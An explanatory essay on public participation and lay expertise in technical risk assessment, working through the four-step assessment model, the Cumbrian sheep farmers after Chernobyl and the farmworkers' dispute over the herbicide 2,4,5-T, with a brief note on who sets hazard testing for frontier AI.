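# Lay expertise and public participation in technical risk assessment, and what carries over to frontier AI

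## What risk assessors do and what the public might add

Risk assessment estimates what harm a substance, machine or activity could do, to whom, and how likely that harm is. Governments rely on it when they approve pesticides, limit food additives, or choose toxic waste sites. Toxicologists, epidemiologists, engineers and other specialists do most of the work, and officials use the results to decide what to permit. In the 1960s and 1970s, a participation movement in the United States pressed federal agencies to include the public in these decisions, and scholars and officials have argued ever since about what people without scientific credentials contribute. Some of these people have known of hazards that official assessors missed, while others have raised false alarms.

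### Four steps from hazard to risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm, and how bad the harm would be. (Some textbooks, such as LibreTexts' *Risk Assessment*, use "risk" for the probability alone.) A solvent with a poisonous vapour is the same hazard outdoors and in a small, badly ventilated room, but the risk to the person using it is much higher in the room.

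The standard procedure for getting from hazard to risk has four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, set out these steps in its opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*. Congress had ordered a study of how federal agencies assessed hazardous substances after critics attacked US government decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and nitrites in food. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) described practice at that time as consistent with the Red Book.

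For example, manufacturers add nitrite to bacon as a preservative, partly to prevent botulism. Nitrite can react with other compounds in the meat to form nitrosamines, several of which cause cancer in laboratory animals.

In hazard identification, assessors determine whether exposure to a substance can raise the incidence of some health condition. For nitrosamines, they would look at studies of disease in people, experiments on animals, quick laboratory tests for genetic damage, and how closely the molecule resembles known carcinogens. Human studies are the most convincing but the hardest to get, because the risk is often low, cancer takes years to appear, and people encounter many substances at once. The committee counted 25 points in this step where assessors have to choose between defensible options, such as whether one positive animal study is enough, whether the control group was a fair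 comparison, and whether benign tumours should count equally with malignant ones. Probably only some benign tumours turn malignant, and an assessor who counts them all is more likely to find a hazard.

The choice of which substances to examine comes before all of these. By the committee's figures, only about 7,000 of more than 5,000,000 known substances had ever been tested for carcinogenicity. The committee treated this choice separately, as agenda-setting, but it belongs to hazard identification in any useful sense of the term, because nobody can identify a hazard in a substance that nobody examines.

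In dose-response assessment, assessors estimate how the incidence of harm changes with the dose. Animals in cancer experiments get far larger doses than people get from food. Under the practice of the time, one group received the highest dose it could tolerate, another received half of that, and a control group received none. Assessors then fitted a curve to one or two data points and extended it down to the doses people eat. The estimated risk at those doses depends heavily on the choice of curve. In the one-hit model, a single event in a cell can start a tumour, and the probability of cancer at dose *d* is 1 − e^(−*qd*), where *q* is a constant fitted to the data. At low doses this is very nearly *qd*, so halving the dose halves the risk. In the multihit model, a tumour needs several events, and risk falls faster than the dose does.

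A Research Council study of 1981 applied both models, and an intermediate one called the multistage model, to an experiment with one carcinogenic nitrosamine, and calculated the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03 parts per billion under the one-hit model, 0.04 under the multistage model and 2.7 under the multihit model. A dose of 2.7 parts per billion thus carries a risk of one in a million under the multihit model and roughly 90 in a million under the one-hit model. No practicable experiment could show which model is right. The largest on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed only to measure the dose that causes a 1 per cent increase in tumours. Assessors must also convert a rat's dose into a human one, by body weight, surface area or some other measure, and the committee estimated that this choice could change the estimated risk by a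 factor of up to 35. The older, simpler method for food additives was to find a dose at which animals show no effect and then apply a safety factor, but the National Academies committee pointed out that this also involved untested assumptions about low doses.

In exposure assessment, assessors measure or estimate how much of the substance people take in, how often and for how long. For bacon, this depends on how people store it, how they cook it and how often they eat it, which all vary widely. Assessors choose how to account for this variation, whether to use a single figure or a range, and how to treat people who may be more vulnerable, such as pregnant women and young children.

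In risk characterisation, assessors combine the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of how much illness to expect. The committee held that this step requires no new scientific knowledge. Assessors must still decide which groups to put first and how to convey the uncertainty from the earlier steps. An average over the whole population could look reassuring even if children who eat bacon every day faced a much higher risk.

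The committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management, which is the choice among regulatory options and can take account of costs, politics and whether a risk is acceptable. It did not claim that assessment was free of values. When the science does not settle a choice, an assessor may pick the option that errs on the side of protecting health, and the committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". Even when a scientist believes she is making a purely technical judgement, such as which animal data to use, she draws on facts, experience and personal values that are hard to separate. Outsiders can therefore contribute to assessment, though less than it may seem, because few people without training will have a useful opinion on questions such as how to group tumours for statistical purposes.

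### The deficit model

Experts whose assessments fail to reassure the public have often concluded that people disagree because they know too little, and that better information would persuade them. Scholars call this assumption the deficit model. In a debate on nuclear power in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Manpreet Sethi suggested that public distrust often came from a lack of knowledge caused by experts' poor communication. Schmid (2016) objected that this view ignored decades of social science research.

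One objection to the model is that people may know the figures but judge by other criteria. Americans worried more about hazardous waste sites near their homes than about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, although radon posed the greater risk. Fiorino (1989), in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, denied that this was irrational, because people also care whether a risk is fairly distributed, whether the community can control its source, and whether the institutions in charge are competent and trustworthy. This argument explains the worry about waste sites well, but it is less able to explain why people worried less about radon, where ignorance may have played a part. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, described the idea that the public has a richer sense of risk as the prevailing explanation, but disputed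 it.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, has raised a more radical objection about framing, the choice of which questions, harms and alternatives an assessment covers. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, granted that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training, but argued that the public often disagrees about which questions are worth asking. Once officials have defined a new technology as a "risk issue", they can explain dissent only as rejection or misunderstanding of the risk science, so the deficit model keeps returning even after critics have discredited it.

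For example, official accounts of the risk from the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covered only health effects, according to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996). Many Nevadans also wanted to know how the repository would affect the local economy, and thought it unfair that a state with no nuclear power plants should take the nation's nuclear waste. Better information about radiation doses would not have addressed either concern. Other disputes are about facts, such as whether a given exposure causes a given disease, and the public can be wrong about those. The deficit model therefore fails as a general explanation, but ignorance may still explain a particular dispute.

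### Experts without certificates

"Lay expertise" is the usual name for relevant specialist knowledge held by people without formal credentials in the field. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, refused to use the phrase. They quote a dictionary that defines a layman as someone who is not an expert, which makes "lay expertise" a contradiction in terms, and they argue that the phrase encourages the idea that anyone might be an expert. In their view, the people other scholars call lay experts are simply experts whom no institution has certified, and they are found in small specialist groups, not throughout the population. Collins and Evans use the term "experience-based expertise" instead.

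Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Collins and Evans point out that a person may have spent a great deal of time lying in bed without gaining any skill that others lack. An astrologer does have a skill that takes years to master, but it has no bearing on whether a chemical is safe. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to offer on how to decide whether a skill is relevant, beyond asking whether it is continuous with the science concerned, and this is a serious gap for anyone running an assessment.

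They also distinguish two levels of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough skill in a field to add to its knowledge or practice. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to discuss it competently with its practitioners, without being able to do the work. The distinction came from their own field, where sociologists who study physicists learn to talk about physics but rarely do any. In the bacon example, a butcher who has cured meat for thirty years has contributory expertise in curing, and a journalist who has spent years among toxicologists may have interactional expertise in toxicology.

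Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge if at least one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. If toxicologists learned enough about curing to follow the butcher, they could use his knowledge without his learning any toxicology. If they would not, he would have to learn their language or find a representative who spoke it. Formal qualifications in another science do not help, so a geologist counts as a member of the public on nitrosamines, with a citizen's right to a say but no special authority. Wynne rejects such a clean split between technical and political questions, and how far participation should extend remains in dispute.

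### Three reasons for letting the public in

Daniel Fiorino, whose argument about radon appears above, was a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* he complained that researchers tested ways of communicating risk to the public but did almost no research on how the public could communicate with officials and experts. In 1990 he distinguished three reasons for public participation, and later work, including *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), has used them to judge it. The substantive reason is that participation improves decisions by bringing in more of the relevant information. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to a say, whatever they know. The instrumental reason is that people more readily accept decisions they had a part in.

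Only the substantive reason includes the claim that participation finds hazards. An agency could hold hearings that respected everyone's rights and won broad acceptance but turned up no new facts. A single worker could also reveal a serious hazard in a letter, without any democratic procedure.

There is less evidence for the substantive reason than its popularity suggests. In 1996 the National Academies committee on risk characterisation found little systematic knowledge about what works in public participation, because agencies that had tried it rarely reported the results. The committee still favoured broad participation, relying largely on case studies, reviews of them and its members' experience. It warned that the process could take time and money and help those who profit from delay. Scholars also tend to write up striking episodes, so case studies can show that people without credentials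 sometimes find hazards, and how, but they give little idea of how often this happens.

### What outsiders can supply

Outsiders can supply four different things, and each enters the assessment at a different place. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Contribution | Where it enters | Example with bacon |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about local conditions | Mainly exposure assessment | People in one region fry their bacon much longer than the assessors assumed |
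| Early reports of harm | Hazard identification, including the choice of what to examine | Workers in a curing plant notice an unusual number of illnesses among themselves |
| Criticism of a study's design | Hazard identification and dose-response assessment | A consumer group points out that the comparison group ate cured meat too |
| Judgements about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable | Framing, risk characterisation and risk management | Citizens debate how much cancer risk to accept in return for protection against botulism |

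Claims about local conditions are usually the easiest to check, because someone can go and look. The 1996 committee valued local knowledge as a way to test whether the assumptions in a technical analysis were reasonable.

Early reports of harm are easier to misread. People who fall ill know when the illness began and what came before it, often in more detail than any official record. But nobody can tell from a handful of cases how many people would have fallen ill anyway. Such a report is a reason to investigate, and its value depends on what the investigation finds.

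Whether a criticism of a study's design is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. But a critic generally needs interactional expertise to put it in a form that researchers will answer, and acquiring that expertise takes time and access.

Judgements about which harms matter differ from the other contributions because no measurement can settle them. At Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, a working group of interested parties asked for different analyses depending on whether people would later farm a given piece of land. The land's future use depended on what people wanted, and it determined which exposures the scientists had to study. Scientific credentials give no one special authority over these wishes, and neither does attending a meeting, since those who attend may not share the views of those who stay at home. One group may make several of these contributions at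 once, and be right about one but badly wrong about another.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks for users. The developers mostly decide which hazards to test their own models for, and several have published safety frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they look for. Government institutes and independent researchers also test some models, often with access that the developer grants. In the vocabulary of 1983, developers largely control hazard identification.

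## Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl, 1986 to 2012

In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms across Britain, and government scientists badly underestimated how long the contamination would last. Brian Wynne studied how the scientists dealt with sheep farmers in Cumbria, a county in north-west England. He first described the case in the magazine *Environment* in 1989, and by 2002 Collins and Evans regarded it as close to the standard example of lay expertise. The farmers knew more than the scientists about sheep and grass, but the scientists' main mistake was about soil chemistry, which the farmers did not know either. People who retell the case often suggest instead that the farmers were right and the scientists wrong.

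### From reassurance to an indefinite ban

The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986. The radioactive cloud travelled about 4,000 kilometres with almost no rain, according to *The science of the lambs* (2009), and then met thunderstorms over the British uplands. The rain brought down radioactive caesium-134 and caesium-137, which pass from grass into the meat of grazing animals.

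*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) dates the storms to 2–4 May and 7 May. The government assured people there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in samples of Cumbrian lamb. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The official action level was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram for both forms of caesium combined. On 20 June the ministry imposed a three-week ban on moving or slaughtering sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales, and similar restrictions followed in Scotland on 24 June.

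A three-week ban did little damage, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. But on 10 July, the day before it was due to end, the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, told Parliament that controls would continue. By then, tests had found 54 sheep in England and 68 in Wales above the action level, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

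Nisbet gave these figures for the farms and sheep under restriction in June 1986:

| | Farms | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 |
| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 |
| Total | 9,792 | 4,278,000 |

Elsewhere in the same chapter she put the number of farms at about 9,000. Wearne's *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, gave 9,800. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) gave much lower figures of over 4,000 farms in Britain and about 500 in Cumbria, with the Cumbrian number falling to 150 within three months. His figure for Britain may date from after the government had released some areas. But he described the 500 as the initial number for Cumbria, which is hard to reconcile with 1,670 for England.

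The indefinite ban threatened the hill farmers with ruin. They depended on selling their lambs in late summer and autumn, because unsold lambs would eat the limited valley grass that the breeding ewes needed. On 18 August the government introduced the Mark and Release scheme. Inspectors held a radiation monitor against each live sheep and marked the animal with indelible paint if the reading was too high. The farmer could sell or move a marked sheep, but nobody could slaughter it until its caesium had fallen. In later years, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1999), this meant three months on clean grazing.

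The scheme kept contaminated meat off the market. Inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the action level. But the scheme was hard on farmers, who had to give five days' notice of a sale, name the market, and gather their sheep for testing. The price of marked sheep collapsed. Some lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear, and sold them at a large profit.

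### The error in the forecast

The forecast of three weeks was partly right. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. If a lamb starts at *C*₀ becquerels per kilogram and eats only clean food, its concentration after *t* days is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/12)

On clean pasture, a lamb's contamination halves every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram falls to 1,000 in about a week and to about 450 in three weeks. Three weeks would have been enough to bring any lamb that started below about 3,400 under 1,000.

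The formula fails if the lamb keeps eating caesium. Halving every 12 days means losing about 5.8 per cent a day, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram loses about 87 becquerels per kilogram in a day. If it absorbs that much from the grass every day, its level doesn't fall. The forecast therefore also assumed that the caesium would soon disappear from the grass.

The scientists expected rain to wash the caesium into the soil, where it would stay. This does happen in the lowland clay soils they had studied, because caesium ions lodge between the thin layers of clay minerals, where plant roots can hardly reach them. But the soils of the Cumbrian fells (high, open hills) are acidic and peaty. Caesium remains chemically mobile in such soil, so roots take it up, new grass contains it, and the sheep eat it again. According to Wynne, researchers had studied caesium in peaty soil before, but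 they had measured physical processes such as erosion and how deep the caesium sank, not whether plants could still take it up.

Radioactive decay was little help either. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so only about 45 per cent of it decayed during the 26 years of restrictions.

Throughout the summer of 1986 the scientists still believed that contamination levels would soon drop, and they advised farmers to keep their lambs. Some farmers who followed this advice lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. It took the scientists another two years to work out why the contamination persisted.

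By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by about 90 per cent, but it barely changed over the next decade. In January 1996 about 122,600 hectares of the UK were still under restriction, according to Hansard (1996). Ten years later, 374 farms were still restricted, as FoodNavigator reported in *UK sheep above radioactive safety limits due to Chernobyl* (2006). In 2012, 335 farms remained under restriction, 327 in north Wales and only 8 in Cumbria.

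### What the farmers knew

Wynne and his colleagues Peter and Jean Williams carried out more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with farmers, farmers' wives, farmers' representatives, ministry officials and scientists. They spoke to several of them again, and also attended markets and public meetings.

In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the biologist Lewis Wolpert reviewed a later book containing the study. He asked why there were no interviews with scientists, and whether the episode was much more than a typical conflict with a local authority. Wynne's 1992 notes show that the original research did include interviews with scientists. However, Wynne quoted farmers at length and scientists hardly at all, so his readers mostly get the farmers' side.

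The study's most famous example is a field trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists hoped that spreading it on the hills would keep caesium out of the sheep. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming open fells and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. Wynne wrote that the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

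In a note, Wynne acknowledged that the scientists had published a different explanation for the sheep's weight loss, suggesting that the bentonite itself might have caused it. Weights from fenced sheep on untreated plots could help decide between the two explanations, since fencing would have affected those sheep too, but Wynne did not give any. Whatever caused the weight loss, the farmers had a good objection, because penned sheep are a poor guide to what sheep eat when they can wander over a whole fell, as even Wolpert accepted.

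The dispute over valley grass had more serious consequences for the farmers. Officials advised them to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley pasture. This was sensible for a single lamb, since three weeks on clean grass removes about 70 per cent of the caesium. Hill farmers already normally fattened lambs on improved lowland pasture for about three weeks before sale, but they did not have enough grass to keep all their lambs there for longer. One farmer told Wynne that the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". Farmers sell lambs in batches so that those left behind have more to eat and fatten faster. Keeping them all would also damage the next year's lamb crop, because the ewes would go hungry.

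Farmers also noticed how unreliable the measurements were. They watched scientists choose where to take samples and saw readings vary over short distances. One farmer said that 13 or 14 sheep failed the test one day, but only three of them failed when the inspector tested them again. He pointed out that an inspector has to hold the monitor against a sheep's backside, and sheep jump about.

His doubts were reasonable. Retesting only the sheep that failed could lower the number of failures but not raise it, because sheep that passed by luck were not measured again. But the scheme had a margin for error, at least in its later years. Field (2011), in *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas*, explained that a sheep passed only if it had no more than a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding the limit. Most sheep that failed were therefore probably below the limit.

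Officials also made more basic mistakes. One farmer told Wynne that an official had expected contamination levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw. The farmer had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw. Another farmer explained how much farms differed within his own small valley, and complained that officials thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe".

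All of this knowledge concerned how sheep graze and how a hill farm works. It could have improved the exposure assessment by showing where sheep picked up caesium, and it could have prevented some bad advice. It would not have corrected the forecast, since Wynne reported no farmer who predicted that caesium would stay mobile in peat. Collins and Evans, who count the farmers as experts by experience, credited them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. But farmers can't see caesium, and hardly anyone had looked for it on the high fells before 1986, so years of working there could not teach them how it behaved.

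Some ecologists told Wynne after the event that they had understood the problem and warned the government at the time. They thought the government had not listened because physicists' views dominated official advice. Hindsight may have affected their accounts, and Wynne left the matter for further research. If they were right, though, the government could have corrected its forecast by consulting a wider range of scientists, and a panel of farmers would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

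In evidence to the House of Commons Agriculture Committee in 1988, a local campaign group, Cumbrians Opposed to a Radioactive Environment, pointed out another omission. It noted that the National Radiological Protection Board, the government's adviser on radiation, had issued emergency reference levels only a month before Chernobyl and had overlooked sheep meat completely. A hill farmer with no knowledge of radiation could probably have said in 1986 which foods to examine.

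### The Sellafield dispute

Many farmers did not believe that the caesium came from Chernobyl. They suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast just below the contaminated fells. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor fire there released radioactive iodine and caesium over much the same area as the later Chernobyl fallout. Nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks, and the authorities kept much about the accident secret.

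The farmers had several reasons for their suspicion. On the ministry's map, the area still under restriction formed a crescent close to Sellafield. A map based on vegetation samples did not quite match one based on rainfall, which suggested that something besides the rain had added caesium. One farmer observed that the hot spots were just where steam from the cooling towers hit the hillside. Wynne pointed out that low cloud and mist can deposit radioactive material directly on hills, but this doesn't show that the steam contained any.

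The farmers also asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986. It first referred them to a document with only later data, and then to measurements from the coastal strip. They concluded that officials either were hiding figures or had never looked. According to Nisbet, nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands.

The scientists' record also counted against them. They had said confidently that Chernobyl would have no effect, then just as confidently that the effect would last three weeks, and they did not admit their mistakes. When they declared with the same confidence that the caesium had not come from Sellafield, many farmers saw no reason to believe them. Wynne's main argument is that people judge scientific claims by their experience of the institutions behind them, and that this is rational. It is a sensible way to decide how much to trust a source,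 especially for people who cannot check the claim. But a source with a bad record can still be right, and the farmers' distrust did not show where the caesium had come from.

The geographic pattern of contamination suggests that Sellafield was not the main source. Wales had three times as many restricted farms as England in 1986, and nearly all the farms still restricted in 2012 were in north Wales, more than 100 kilometres from Sellafield. Heavy rain in May 1986 and peaty soil explain the contamination in both Wales and Cumbria, though Sellafield may still have contributed some of it in Cumbria.

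The scientists relied on the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, with a half-life of about two years, so the ratio rises as the material ages. (Wynne gave the half-life as less than one year, but this does not affect his argument.) The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. It was about ten to one in typical Sellafield material, because the plant usually stored used fuel for several years before reprocessing it. Caesium from the 1957 fire or the weapons tests of the 1950s would have had almost no caesium-134 left by 1986.

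For the first year or more, the scientists presented this ratio as a fingerprint that cleared Sellafield. Later, Wynne wrote, they admitted that only about half of the observed caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. He cited evidence to the Agriculture Committee and articles in *Farmers Weekly*, both from 1988.

The ratio could have revealed such a mixture. Suppose a fraction *f* of the caesium-137 in a sample came from Chernobyl, and the rest was so old that it had no caesium-134 left. In mid-1986 the ratio would be about 2/*f*, so pure Chernobyl caesium would give 2 and a half-and-half mixture would give 4. Researchers could therefore test the claim by measuring both forms in soil samples from the fells and correcting for decay since the accident. They would also have to report how deep the samples went, because a deep core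 would take in more old caesium than a shallow one.

Without such measurements, the 50 per cent figure is only testimony that Wynne passed on. He did not make clear whether it referred to soil, grass or sheep. Older caesium could make up half of the caesium in soil but much less of that in fresh grass, particularly soon after new fallout has landed on the leaves. The ratio also cannot separate the 1957 fire from weapons tests, since caesium from both would look the same by 1986. So even if the figure is right, it does not show how much of the caesium came from Windscale.

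Wynne's 1992 paper does not support the claim, made in some later summaries of his work, that Sellafield turned out to be the true source. Even on the 50 per cent figure, Chernobyl contributed as much caesium as all the other sources together. If half the caesium in a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram predated Chernobyl, the lamb would have measured about 750 without the accident, which is below the limit.

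The farmers had a stronger case when they complained that nobody had tested the fells after the 1957 fire. If scientists had tracked the fire's caesium through the peat and into the grass, they would probably have learned that it stays mobile, and would not have promised that the ban would be short. One farmer told Wynne that nobody really knew what the fire had done to the land, "because they never tested it". His criticism of the science was good, even though his neighbours were probably wrong about the main source of the caesium.

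Many farmers had relatives, friends or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they refused to repeat these suspicions to journalists, though they shared them with Wynne's team in long private interviews. A public hearing might have produced little comment on Sellafield, and officials could easily have mistaken the silence for agreement.

### Cooperation and the end of the controls

The farmers' relations improved first with scientists who worked locally. The Institute of Terrestrial Ecology had a laboratory in south Cumbria, and its staff became known for speaking plainly and admitting what they did not know. They had produced the first national maps of the contamination, which *The Guardian* published in July 1986 after someone had pressed the laboratory's director to withhold them. Some scientists who came to take samples stayed for several days and talked with the farmers. Farmers also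 helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them. Nisbet described this as "co-expertise", in which farmers and specialists gradually combined their knowledge. Her account is partly a participant's, since she had worked on some of these projects, but she acknowledged that the process took many years and that the farmers never stopped mistrusting central government.

In 1997 the National Radiological Protection Board asked farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to Mark and Release. One was to give sheep a slow-release capsule of Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces the absorption of caesium in the gut. Others were improving the upland pasture, bringing in clean feed, and testing sheep at market instead of on the farm. The farmers or other groups rejected many of these because some would have harmed protected landscapes, some cost too much for what they achieved,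 and others threatened the image of upland lamb as a natural product. Mark and Release therefore continued. For the first 20 years, according to Nisbet, the people involved overwhelmingly preferred to keep it because buyers trusted meat from sheep that inspectors had tested.

The controls ended because officials changed how they assessed the risk. The limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram applies to meat, but the harm also depends on how much of it a person eats. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which issues guidance on radiation safety, recommended in 2007 and 2009 that authorities consider the dose people actually receive. This dose is measured in millisieverts, a unit that accounts for the harm radiation does to the body.

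The Food Standards Agency surveyed farms in the summers of 2010 and 2011. Inspectors tested sheep soon after they came off the hills, when their caesium levels were highest. Field reported that only 4 of 78 farms had any sheep above the limit and the highest reading was 1,433 becquerels per kilogram. He then estimated the dose to a "representative person", someone whose habits lead to a higher exposure than most people's. He assumed this person ate 20 kilograms of sheep meat a year, all from a single restricted farm, including some of the more contaminated meat.

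The estimated doses ranged from less than 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts a year, depending on the farm. The person assumed in these estimates would receive 0.26 millisieverts a year if all the meat were exactly at the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. That is 0.013 millisieverts per kilogram, so a customer would have to eat about 77 kilograms of such meat in a year to reach 1 millisievert, the reference level that Field used. A kilogram from the most contaminated sheep in the survey would give about 0.02 millisieverts.

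Field also showed that a farm where no sheep exceeded the old limit could expose its customers to more caesium than a farm where a few did. Nobody eats the same sheep all year, so a customer's dose depends mainly on the average level in the flock. Inspectors were testing about 75,000 sheep a year in north Wales, and fewer than 0.5 per cent failed. No sheep in Cumbria had failed for several years. The scheme still cost about £320,000 a year for monitoring and about £335,000 for payments to farmers, who received £1.30 for each sheep tested, the same as in 1986.

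The agency discussed the results with farmers, unions and the meat trade, and held a public consultation from November 2011 to February 2012. It received 15 responses, four of them from farmers in the restricted area. Most agreed with the risk assessment, but some farmers, mainly in Wales, opposed lifting the controls because meat from a few sheep above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram would reach the shops. They accepted that the meat was safe, but feared that customers would not understand this and that Welsh lamb would lose its reputation. The dose estimates did not cover the market, and the farmers knew from experience how much their income depended on it.

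The agency lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012. It had received no negative comments from consumers, although some people it consulted thought it could have done more to explain how becquerels in the meat related to the risk of eating it.

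## British farmworkers and the herbicide 2,4,5-T

In 1980, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was in dispute with farmworkers over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. The government's scientific advisers judged it safe if used as recommended. The National Union of Agricultural and Allied Workers wanted it banned, and argued that its members often could not use it as recommended. The union had little proof that the herbicide had made anyone ill, but it knew better than the advisers how people sprayed it. Irwin argued in *Citizen Science* (1995) that this knowledge was expertise in its own right.

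### The weedkiller and its contaminant

2,4,5-T (2,4,5-trichlorophenoxyacetic acid) imitates a plant hormone that controls growth, so broad-leaved plants grow uncontrollably and die, while most grasses survive. Foresters and farmers used it against scrub, brambles and nettles. In Vietnam, American forces sprayed it as one of the two ingredients of Agent Orange.

Overheating the mixture while making 2,4,5-T also produces TCDD, a dioxin far more poisonous than the herbicide. Any 2,4,5-T on sale could contain traces of it, and the amount depended on how carefully the factory worked.

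The United States first restricted 2,4,5-T in October 1969. An EPA advisory committee wrote that this followed a report by Bionetics Research Laboratories that many mice and rats dosed in early pregnancy had deformed offspring. The laboratory's sample contained about 27 milligrams per kilogram of the contaminant TCDD, roughly 270 times the later international limit of 0.1, so TCDD might have caused the deformities. But researchers who repeated the work with purer 2,4,5-T still found cleft palates in mice at high doses. More than ten years after the Bionetics results, Jerry Wiggin, a junior British agriculture minister, said that he knew of no evidence of foetal abnormalities in animals exposed to 2,4,5-T, according to Hansard.

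Britain tightened its limit on TCDD tenfold in May 1980, to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, once government chemists could measure such small amounts in the finished product. They had already tested most of the products on sale and found none above the new limit, as Wiggin reported in Hansard.

### Safe if used as recommended

Ministers relied on the Advisory Committee on Pesticides, a group of independent scientists under Professor Robert Kilpatrick. By early 1980 they had referred 2,4,5-T to it nine times in ten years. In July 1978 the minister then responsible called its latest advice "entirely reassuring" and asked it to write a document the public could consult (Hansard). The committee published a full review in March 1979. The agriculture minister, Peter Walker, summarised its conclusion as being that 2,4,5-T products were safe to use provided, "as with all chemicals, they are used as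 recommended" (Hansard).

The argument for this conclusion was conventional. Animal experiments indicated which doses were harmful, the limit on TCDD kept the contaminant low, and a worker who followed the instructions would take in much less than a harmful dose. Lavy and Mattice (1983) later tested the last step on American forestry crews. They measured the herbicide in the air the workers breathed, on patches attached to their clothes, and in their urine during and after spraying. Every worker's exposure was well below the doses that had poisoned laboratory animals. This supports the committee's conclusion, though crews may spray more carefully than usual when they know they are being monitored.

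The law did very little to make anyone follow the recommendations. Britain had no regulations specific to 2,4,5-T, and safe use depended on the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, according to Hansard. Agricultural inspectors made about 33,000 visits a year to farms and forests and investigated complaints about spraying, an employment minister said in Hansard. Britain had more than 200,000 farms, so inspectors would visit the average farm less than once in six years, and probably not on a day when someone was spraying.

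### The union's dossier

In November 1979 Walker invited the union to submit a paper to the committee and offered to arrange a meeting. The union's dossier reached the ministry on 12 March 1980. According to Hansard, Wiggin told the Commons the next day that the dossier was marked, "perhaps inappropriately", *Not a minute longer*. Neither he nor the MPs who questioned him said how many cases it contained.

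The union had asked its members about their work with the herbicide and about illness in their families. The dossier therefore contained both case histories, in which families linked miscarriages, birth defects and other illnesses to spraying, and descriptions of the work. Members reported spraying in wind that blew the chemical back at them. Protective clothing was torn, or the farmer had never supplied any. Labels went unread. Employers wanted the job finished whatever the weather, and a worker on a small farm could not easily refuse.

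In a 1989 essay on frameworks of rationality in risk management, Wynne pointed out that the committee's verdict assumed the factory kept dioxin out of the product every time, the drum arrived with legible instructions, and the user had working equipment, the right weather and the right clothes. The scientists were experts on what would happen under those conditions, but the farmworkers knew how often the conditions weren't met.

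Some evidence from elsewhere suggested that the union's members were not unusual. In 1979 a New Zealand student newspaper, since digitised by NZETC, quoted a medical journal study in which more than half of sprayers wore no protection while mixing the chemical. Mixing is risky because the worker handles the concentrate.

### The committee's reply

The committee answered in December 1980, in Kilpatrick's *Further review of the safety for use in the UK*. It did not accept that the cases showed harm from 2,4,5-T. The families could not document how much of the chemical anyone had absorbed, or when, and the union had no comparison group of similar, unexposed families.

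The second objection is hard to answer. About 15 per cent of recognised pregnancies end in miscarriage. If the families of workers who sprayed 2,4,5-T had 2,000 pregnancies, about 300 would miscarry even if the herbicide were harmless. A union that asked its members for cases could fill a dossier from those 300 alone. Families who already suspected the spray were also more likely to reply, and more likely to remember a day of spraying shortly before a loss.

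To find an effect, researchers would have to count all the pregnancies in an exposed group and an unexposed group. If spraying raised the miscarriage rate from 15 to 20 per cent, they would need about 900 pregnancies in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. The government could have organised a study of this size, but a trade union could hardly have done so.

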